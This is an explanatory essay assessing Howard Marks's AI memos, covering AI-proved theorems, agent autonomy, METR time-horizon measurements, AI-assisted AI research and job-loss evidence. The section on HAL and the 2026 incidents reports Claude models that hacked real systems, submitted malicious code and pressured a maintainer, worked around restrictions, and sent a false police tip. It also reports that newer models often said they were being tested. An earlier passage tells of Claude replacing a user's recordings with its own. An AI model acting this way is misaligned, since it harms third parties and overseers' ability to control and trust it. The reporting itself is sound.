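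For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Changing the minus signs to plus signs removes the shortcuts that make large determinants quick to calculate.

Both results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, though several without one had. Some readers missed the irony of his title and scolded him for belittling the models.

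These results badly weaken the argument for a ceiling, because the theorems were new even though the models certainly borrowed from earlier work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). OpenAI's proof that the equations describing fluids can break down, with part of the fluid starting to flow infinitely fast, relied heavily on the work of the mathematician Diego Córdoba, according to Quanta Magazine. Either rearranging earlier work in this way can produce new mathematics, or the models do more than rearrange.

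A sceptic could still say that the new results came from old methods, which seems partly true of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that both proofs appear to use a "highly nontrivial" compression step and then finish with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. They did not use the elaborate programme that mathematicians had built to attack the problem. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

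The October release included a clearer case of a new method, a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, complained that the paper was horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. But she also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a scheme for encoding information unlike those specialists already used. Her messages appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). They are one expert's first impressions, though she had little reason to flatter the paper.

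### How much of the work was human

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that AI did not solve the problem alone. He pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and that no new technique or concept had yet emerged from the proof.

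He was right about the guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when an expert guides it, and Marks's tutorial is similar evidence for a model given a careful prompt.

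It was too early to judge the techniques, because Marcus was writing two days after the release of a proof that nobody had been able to read. He gave its length as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later admitted was a joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

The point about guidance also doesn't apply to the other results. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting. In November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quoted, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

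But people chose these problems, and Marks had also asked whether AI could think of things nobody had told it to think of. There is a little evidence that it can. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had come across a different new result in the attempt. Finding something close to an assigned problem is still easier than noticing a question no one has thought to ask, as in the example of the apple and gravity.

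Fortnow still sees some limit to what AI can do. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The problem asks whether a computer can always find an answer quickly if it can check one quickly. In December, after the November proofs, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) repeated the advice not to expect AI to settle the problem soon.

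He may be right about this problem, but his own record gives reason to doubt predictions about the limits of AI. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. Less than five years later, he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI would find the proofs itself. He has given up predicting what it will prove next.

### Unsolved problems and unprecedented situations

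Claude had told Marks in February that AI was weaker in truly unprecedented situations, which it defined as those "with no pattern in the training data to draw on". It said that it was open to debate how much weaker AI was and whether the gap was closing. Marks introduced this passage as confirmation that AI might be unable to answer questions nobody had answered before.

Those are different claims. An unsolved problem can have plenty of precedent, and the Riemann hypothesis had 167 years of partial results, failed attempts and related theorems, much of it in text that a model could learn from. The proofs of 2026 show that Marks's version was wrong, but they reveal much less about Claude's, because these problems did have patterns to draw on.

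Alpöge and Claude could also try an idea and use Lean to check whether the finished argument held. By contrast, a government deciding in early 2020 whether to close schools because of a new virus had little data and no program to check its reasoning. Even afterwards, nobody could see what would have happened under the other choice, so experts still disagree about who was right. Many of the investment decisions Marks cares most about are closer to the school decision than to proving a theorem.

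Marcus made the same distinction. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics, and he doubted that much of this would help in biology, business or robotics. He compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he thought had led to little else. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and explain finance to investors.

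Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, reacted to the proof with alarm. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting its methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". He and a critic who thinks people overrate AI thus agree that testing is what matters, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested. Yudkowsky includes the work of improving AI itself, so if he is right, the limit to testable problems is much less reassuring.

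A model that learns to reason well about problems with checkable answers may also reason better about other problems. People often assume the same of mathematicians, but it is only sometimes true. The proofs can't settle the question because they don't measure judgment on problems without checkable answers.

### Whether the buyer should care

Claude's second argument, which Marks found convincing, doesn't depend on whether a model thinks. Even if a model only matches patterns, it may be able to do the analysis of a research associate who earns $200,000 a year. If it can, Claude wrote, the person paying for the work has no reason to care whether the model is "really" thinking, only whether the work is reliable enough to use.

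AI could transform office work even if no model understands anything, and people can buy software without first settling whether it thinks. Marks could therefore reasonably set aside the question of consciousness when he estimated how important the technology would be.

But Claude went too far when it said that the economic implications would be identical even if the sceptic were right about everything. The sceptic also claims that AI can't go beyond known kinds of analysis, and that limit would affect its economic value. A machine that could only repeat such analysis would be worth roughly what people now pay for it, while one that could also make discoveries might be worth far more.

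The argument also assumes that the buyer can tell whether the work is reliable. Claude asserted that it increasingly was, but the extracts contain no test of this. When the work is easy to check, the buyer can ignore how the model works. People could accept the Riemann proof without knowing whether Claude understood prime numbers, because Lean had checked it. When checking is difficult or impossible, the buyer has to judge from the model's past record, and how the model produced that record matters a great deal. An associate who understands why a company's profits rose has some chance of noticing when the reason no longer applies, while a system that has only matched past patterns may keep giving the same answer.

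A buyer may want more than a perfectly reliable answer. Mathematicians have a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and are now trying to find out why it is true, which Aaronson expects to take years.

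## Chatbots, tools and autonomous agents

Claude's tutorial sorted AI into three levels by how much of a job the user hands over. For example, a lender assessing whether a company can repay its debts can ask a model one question or hand it the whole investigation. Marks put these levels at the centre of the February memo because he believed the highest one made AI more than a tool.

### The three levels

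At Level 1, *chat AI*, the model answers the user's questions but does nothing with the answers. As Marks summarised it, this mainly saves the user time on research and thinking. At Level 2, *tool-using AI*, the user instructs the model to find information, analyse it and perform tasks with it, which also saves time on the work itself. The model still does only what the user tells it. At Level 3, *autonomous agents*, the user supplies a goal and requirements for the output, such as its length, its content and the time allowed. The agent does the work, checks it and submits a finished product.

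Suppose an analyst has to report on whether a maker of car parts can repay a loan due in 2029. She might ask a chatbot which figures matter most and learn from its answer about interest cover, which is a company's operating profit divided by the interest it owes. If the ratio is below 1, the profits don't cover the interest. She then finds the accounts, does the sums and writes the report herself.

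When the model can use tools, she tells it to download five years of accounts and calculate the interest cover for each year. It returns a table showing the figure fall from 4.0 to 1.8. She has to notice the fall and decide what to do next, and she tells the model to compare the company's sales with its competitors'.

With an agent, she asks for a ten-page report by five o'clock on whether the company can repay. The agent chooses the documents, finds the fall in interest cover, looks for the cause, writes the report and checks its figures.

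| Part of the job | Chat | Tool use | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Choosing the steps | Analyst | Analyst | Agent |
| Carrying out the steps | Analyst | Model | Agent |
| Checking the result | Analyst | Analyst | Agent, then analyst |
| Deciding whether to lend | Lender | Lender | Lender |

The analyst also has to supply whatever the agent can't look up, such as her impression of the managers from a private meeting. If the loan goes bad, she has to explain it to her employer.

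### Where tool use ends

The boundary between tools and agents is less sharp than the table suggests, because even a narrow instruction leaves some choices open. Say the company owes $50 million a year in interest and has just won a one-off legal settlement of $50 million. A model told only to calculate interest cover has to decide whether to count the settlement as operating profit. Counting it raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.8.

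Claude's definition distinguishes tools from agents by who chooses the steps, not by how long the model works alone. If the analyst wrote out forty detailed steps and left the model to follow them overnight, this would still be tool use, because the model would choose almost nothing. An agent that needs her approval before every action is constantly supervised, but it chooses each action itself. A user can leave anything from one small choice to nearly all of them to the model.

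Claude also described agents as "labor replacement at the task level", but an agent that works autonomously doesn't necessarily replace labour. If the analyst has to recheck every number in the agent's report, she may save little time. A tool that follows instructions reliably could let one analyst do the work of three. Whether AI replaces labour therefore depends on how much checking its work needs as well as on its level of autonomy.

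### When each level arrived

Claude told Marks that AI was at the chat level in 2023 and the tool level in 2024, and had since reached the agent level. This is a fair rough history of what ordinary customers could rely on, but all three levels existed in 2023, although the agents were poor. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT look things up on the web and run code. That same month, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which gave OpenAI's models a goal and let them choose their own steps, but it often got stuck repeating the same ones.

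The dates also skip 2025, although Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in February of that year. Agents already existed when Marks wrote his December memo. The amount of work they could finish before something went wrong changed afterwards, but it differs so much between kinds of work that no single date can mark the change.

### Why Marks thinks autonomy is new

Marks gave two reasons for calling AI different in kind from railways, computers and the internet. People designed those inventions to do existing tasks more efficiently, and none of them had any autonomy. He expects AI to take on tasks nobody imagined for it, and perhaps some that didn't exist until AI "dreamed them up".

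Part of this contrast is wrong. A thermostat turns the heating on and off automatically, and an autopilot adjusts an aircraft's controls without the pilot approving each change. Earlier inventions also did things nobody had done before, such as searching millions of documents in a second.

His argument is stronger if it is about the range of choices. The designer of a thermostat decides in advance everything it can do, which is to turn the heating on or off. An agent can take a goal its developers never thought of and put together a method nobody specified. No railway or earlier computer program could do this across such a wide range of work, so Marks has good grounds for calling it a difference in kind.

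Earlier in the memo, though, he wrote that a model "cannot assign itself tasks (at least not at present)". The two statements are consistent if autonomy means freedom to choose methods but not goals. The agent in the credit example gives itself the task of finding out why interest cover fell, but only because the analyst asked for the report.

Marks was less consistent about methods. He wrote that AI could test software and fix its bugs, but only if the user told it to, "at least at the current stage (read on)". Three pages later he quoted a man whose AI did both without being asked, which makes it an agent rather than the tool Marks had described earlier. An AI that thought up its own tasks would be setting its own goals, which goes beyond all three of Claude's levels.

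### Matt Shumer's post

Matt Shumer's post "Something Big Is Happening" gave Marks his most vivid evidence of agents at work. Shumer wrote that he described an app in plain English, left his computer for four hours and came back to a finished product. By his account, the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons and changed whatever it didn't like. The result was "usually perfect" when he tested it. In the full post, which Marks quoted, Shumer added that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI had just released, had something that felt like judgment and taste.

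In the Fortune version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people still thought worries about a distant virus were overblown. He said that what had happened to programmers would soon happen to everyone who works at a screen.

This is one programmer's account of building apps, with no count of successes and failures. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called it "weaponized hype". He objected that Shumer gave no data and ignored common errors, and recalled that others had failed to reproduce Shumer's claims about his own earlier model. Marcus also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. While she was building an app with teacher-approved recordings of English sounds, Claude deleted the recordings and substituted AI-generated sounds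 that were all slightly wrong.

Marcus's best objection was that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. The research nonprofit METR found in 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in 2026. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason to want measurements as well as Shumer's impressions.

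In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer with nearly the same title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI could complete long and complex tasks at record speed but objected to his alarm. They noted that he had complained that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future, even as he described a tool that let anyone build an app from a few sentences.

Marcus also conceded that something had changed. He quoted a skilled programmer who could now describe a program, leave the AI to write it and "sometimes!" get the right answer. So Shumer and his critics agreed that agents could do such work, but disagreed about whether they did it usually or only sometimes.

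### How long a task AI can finish

METR has a measure that is relevant to this disagreement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may take minutes or many hours.

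To find the horizon, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

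With a horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, β = 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real curves differ in steepness and are least certain at the extremes, but the example shows how a model can impress people with a week's work and still need checking on small jobs.

When Marks wrote the February memo, the most capable public Claude model was Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put its time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the version released two and a half months earlier. These estimates are consistent with the "incredible leap ahead" that Marks described in those months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the actual increase could have been very large or close to zero.

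By November METR had added longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The speed of this growth is better established than the length of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

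Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which started from a horizon of about an hour.

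These horizons apply mostly to software. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised the tasks as unrealistic and the group of human testers as small and biased.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder for models than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of task that models completed 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These estimates were not METR's own measurements of the models, but gaps that large are hard to dismiss.

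METR's November tests also covered the judgment and taste that Shumer thought he saw in February. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving at work that is hard to score, so Shumer may have noticed real progress, but the models could not yet replace an expert's judgment.

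### AI that helps to build AI

Marks also quoted Shumer quoting OpenAI, which described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to find faults in the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Shumer summed this up as "The AI helped build itself", which is accurate if "helped" is taken in its ordinary sense. OpenAI's statement doesn't quantify the help, and people still ran the project.

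Anthropic has since said, in a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

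The code figure is much higher than the research figure because an engineer can decide what to build and let Claude write all of it. The research figure, 26%, comes closer to measuring agents as Claude defined them, since leading research involves choosing its steps. It is also more striking because it was close to zero in the month of Marks's memo.

AI progress has sped up much less than the production of code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR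 reached the estimate.

If both figures are roughly right, 45 times as much code has come with about twice as much progress. Some of the extra code is probably of little use, and researchers also need good ideas and time on scarce chips. But doubling the rate of progress matters a great deal if it produces better models that speed up the work again. In February Shumer quoted Amodei's view that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Claude's 26% share was still well short of that in August, but it had grown fast enough that Amodei's forecast no longer looks far-fetched.

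### Hallucinations, errors and memory

The weaknesses that Marks listed in February, including errors and a limited working memory, remain. So does the risk that AI's brilliance makes people trust it too much.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Marks had heard that AI was "highly motivated" to give the best answer it could and never say that a question was beyond it. Researchers at OpenAI gave a similar explanation in September 2025. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model with a 20% chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by changing what they reward, but a model will still sometimes be wrong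 when it is confident.

Small errors matter more for agents than for chatbots because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake (0.99^100). It does much better if it can catch its own errors, as Shumer's agent did when it clicked through the app. The growth in time horizons suggests that agents have become much better at avoiding or repairing mistakes where they can test their work. It is weaker evidence that they have improved at work like credit reports, because no program can check whether an agent has misread a company's prospects.

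A model's working memory, called its *context window*, is still limited, but agents can summarise earlier work and save notes in files to reread. This lets them continue after the window fills up, though a summary may omit something they need later.

Marks was relaxed about these weaknesses. He recalled that the computers of sixty years ago could do only a few things, yet did more than most people could, and he concluded that AI too could outperform most people despite its flaws. But in the same passage he said that those computers worked "without making mistakes", which AI can't do. People could trust them because they performed their few tasks correctly every time. AI can do many more tasks, but people have to check the results, and it becomes easier to stop checking when the work is usually good.

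### HAL and the incidents of 2026

Marks ended his list with a bigger worry, which he illustrated with Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the computer that manages a spacecraft, rebels when it discovers that the astronaut Dave plans to take back control. Marks asked whether AI might develop motivations of its own, refuse instructions and choose its own course, and whether people could regain control if it did.

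Models already refuse some instructions, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, because developers train them to. In several cases in 2026, models also chose actions that nobody wanted.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September analysis, Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

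The simulation explanation partly excuses those four cases, but a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes it less convincing as a general excuse. In July, with internet access on and some safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

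A user therefore can't find out what an agent will do by asking it what is right. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be due to their believing this. The problem extends beyond one company, since METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

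The analysts did not report a model with an ambition of its own in any of these cases. The models were working on tasks that people had given them, and the problem was the methods they used. The answer to part of Marks's question is therefore yes, because the models did decide on their own course of action. His question about motives is less important than it seems, because an agent whose only goal is to finish its task can do serious damage if it treats a rule, or a person, as an obstacle. HAL, for example, was on a mission that people had assigned when it told Dave that the mission was too important to let him jeopardise it.

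People regained control each time. In October Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But people can't stop a problem until someone notices it. In one of these cases, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

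## Job losses and the loss of purpose

If an agent can write a lender's entire credit report, the lender may no longer need the analyst who used to write it. Marks put his fears about this in postscripts to both memos, apart from his investment advice. He named two problems, joblessness and purposelessness. People can lack purpose even if somebody else pays their bills. Evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other, because a retired teacher may still have plenty of purpose and a clerk may find little in the job.

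In December Marks expected AI to replace large numbers of entry-level workers, people who process paper without using judgment, and junior lawyers who search for precedents. He thought it might also replace junior investment analysts. In February he added that the head of an advertising copywriting department had told him AI could replace 80% of her staff, and that Waymo's driverless cars already handled about a fifth of taxi trips in San Francisco. He couldn't see where enough new jobs would come from.

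He also asked who would pay to support the jobless, and how anyone would become an experienced lawyer or doctor if employers stopped hiring juniors. He feared that voters would blame a few coastal billionaires for putting millions out of work, which would help demagogues. This could happen even without mass unemployment if voters believed that AI was taking the jobs.

### Saving labour and replacing it

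Claude told Marks that a tool making an analyst 20% faster is worth perhaps 20% of her salary, and her employer still needs her. But a tool that does all of her work on some category of tasks, Claude said, is worth everything the employer pays for that work. Claude compared chatbots and tools to faster horses, and agents to the automobile.

This distinction is more useful for explaining what an employer might pay for AI than for predicting who will lose a job. Suppose a firm has six analysts and a tool makes each of them 20% faster. Five can now do the work of six, so if the firm needs no more reports, one analyst loses her job to a tool that only saves labour. But if an agent takes over credit reports completely and the analysts spend the time visiting companies instead, all six may keep their jobs.

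Claude then estimated that if Claude Code handled 30 to 50% of the software industry's structured, pattern-based work, $150–250 billion a year in "labor value" would move to AI compute. Since $150 billion is 30% of $500 billion and $250 billion is 50% of it, the estimate is a wage pool of about $500 billion multiplied by a guess at AI's share of the work. That pool would pay five million people $100,000 each. The passage Marks printed includes neither the source of the pool nor the countries it covers.

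Even if the estimate is right, it measures neither AI companies' revenue nor the number of jobs lost. If a company pays ten programmers $150,000 each and an agent can do 40% of their work, the labour displaced is worth $600,000. If competition between AI suppliers pushes the agent's price down to $60,000, the AI industry receives only that amount. The other $540,000 goes to the company, or to its customers if competitors force it to cut prices.

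The company could cut anywhere from zero to four jobs. It could keep six programmers and produce the same amount of software, or keep all ten and produce about 67% more (1/0.6 = 1.67). Time spent checking the agent's work would reduce both the possible job losses and extra output.

### Output, hours and jobs

Marks supported his fear with an identity from economics. A country's output is the number of hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour:

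Y = H × P

where Y is output, H is hours and P is output per hour, or productivity. He concluded that if AI raises productivity, it will take fewer hours, and so fewer workers, to produce the goods people need.

The conclusion follows if output is fixed. A 10% rise in productivity then cuts hours to 1/1.10 of their former level, a fall of 9.1%. But if output also rises by 10%, hours stay the same, and if it rises by 15%, they increase by 4.5%. The identity holds in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict which will occur.

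Marks considered that output might grow, and asked how people who had lost their jobs could afford the extra goods. Selling those goods creates income for somebody, so a country as a whole can afford what it produces. But the income may go mainly to the owners of AI companies, who may save much of it. His question is a good one about how income is distributed, but it doesn't show that output can't grow.

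Fewer hours needn't mean fewer workers either, since a 9.1% cut could shorten a 40-hour week to about 36 hours. Marks also mentioned, as "an optimistic take", that about 16 million American baby boomers will retire by 2035 and that AI might merely make up for their absence. Those retirees are roughly a tenth of the country's workers, but young people will be looking for their first jobs in the same years.

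Software is a good place to see whether employers respond to higher productivity with more output or fewer hours. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change as a control for other trends.

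Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. The gain was about 50% with stricter controls for trends over time, and the company had bought AI tools without spending limits. For these reasons, He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

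The company wrote more code, and its codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. A company that wanted no more code could have met the same target with half its developers. At this company, work also shifted toward review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and automated review overtook human review.

Code isn't the final product, though, and He and colleagues warn that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity. Suppose programmers with AI write twice as much code but finish only 30% more software. With output fixed, Marks's identity gives a 50% cut in hours if productivity is measured by code, but a 23% cut if it is measured by finished software. An employer who looked at the code and dismissed half the programmers would soon be releasing less software.

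### The optimists' history

The optimists Marks spoke to, mostly people in the technology sector, told him that experts had predicted mass joblessness from farm machinery, factories and the internet, and that new jobs had appeared every time. In an earlier memo, excerpted by the investment firm Marcellus, Marks had quoted optimists making the same argument, that "some new need for labor always pops up".

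In February he admitted that extrapolating from this history was reasonable, and said that nobody can prove that something won't happen. He added that he wasn't enough of a futurist to imagine the new jobs or enough of an optimist to trust that they would come, but that they still might.

These replies are honest but do little to weaken the optimists' case. People who predict that the jobs won't appear can't prove it either. Marks's difficulty in imagining the jobs is also weak evidence, because people have always had that difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also found that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost almost a million, so someone looking for future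 jobs inside existing companies would have missed most of them.

The optimists' version of history understates the harm to workers, because employment in a country can recover over decades while many of the people who lost their jobs never do. Marks had a more recent example in the damage offshoring did to manufacturing workers, and he expected AI to affect more jobs more quickly.

His claim that nothing has ever taken hold as fast as AI is only partly right. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, compared the shares of employed Americans who used computers, the internet and generative AI at work. For computers, the share was 25% seven years after the first mass-market PCs and 46% after sixteen. The internet reached 42% about six years after it opened to business. Generative AI reached 45% by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after OpenAI's GPT-2. By this measure,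 AI has spread much faster than the PC but no faster than the internet. But hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI reached 45% in three and a half years.

Companies have been slower than their employees to adopt AI. Marks wrote in February that 75–80% of companies were using it. Esposito and Zhang report that the US Census Bureau's survey put the share at 17% in November 2025 and 24% in October 2026. Marks's figure may be higher because it came from surveys of large companies, while the Census Bureau also counts small ones.

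In Esposito and Zhang's model, the speed of AI improvement affects how far paid hours fall, because firms can cut the labour in each task as soon as AI improves but need time to find customers for more output. In one simulation, AI becomes 50% more efficient and new projects become easier to start. If the efficiency gain comes all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If it is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2%. After fifteen years, hours are slightly above their starting path in both cases.

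In this model, faster adoption makes the transition about twenty times deeper but doesn't change where it ends. However, the model assumes that AI improves once and then stops, while the length of software tasks that AI can finish has been doubling every few months. If AI keeps improving, workers may retrain for new jobs only to find that AI can do those too.

That possibility weakens the analogy with the past more than speed does. Farm workers displaced by tractors could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't assemble radios or keep accounts. Marks came close to this argument in December, when he wrote that AI might take over cognition, but he did not include it in his three replies. Even so, the takeover would take time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone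 out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and people to have to adapt a lot.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence so far concerns the entry-level workers Marks was worried about. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

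Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people; they did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

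Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began earlier, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) points out. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blame most of the weakness in youth employment on a cooling economy and a skills mismatch.

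But the relative position of exposed young workers had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which higher interest rates wouldn't explain. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, though nobody can yet reliably say how much.

Studies of whole countries find much smaller effects. A Danish study that Esposito and Zhang describe ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result and a similar one for the United States, but also a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. These findings are compatible because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce,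 and jobs that firms never advertise aren't counted as layoffs.

More recent figures weakly suggest a broader pattern. Richardson, writing for ADP Research, reported that employment among workers of all ages fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations in the year to June 2026 and grew by 0.6% in the least exposed. These changes are tiny compared with the losses Marks fears, but they are in the direction he expected.

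His advertising example also has some support. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one online labour platform were earning 5.2% less, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. That drop in earnings is much smaller than an 80% loss of staff, but ChatGPT was much less capable then.

The evidence on junior financial analysts is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns that the payroll result isn't specific to finance and shouldn't be treated as a forecast for investment banking or accounting. Banks could respond to faster drafting and research by hiring fewer juniors or by asking the same teams for deeper analysis.

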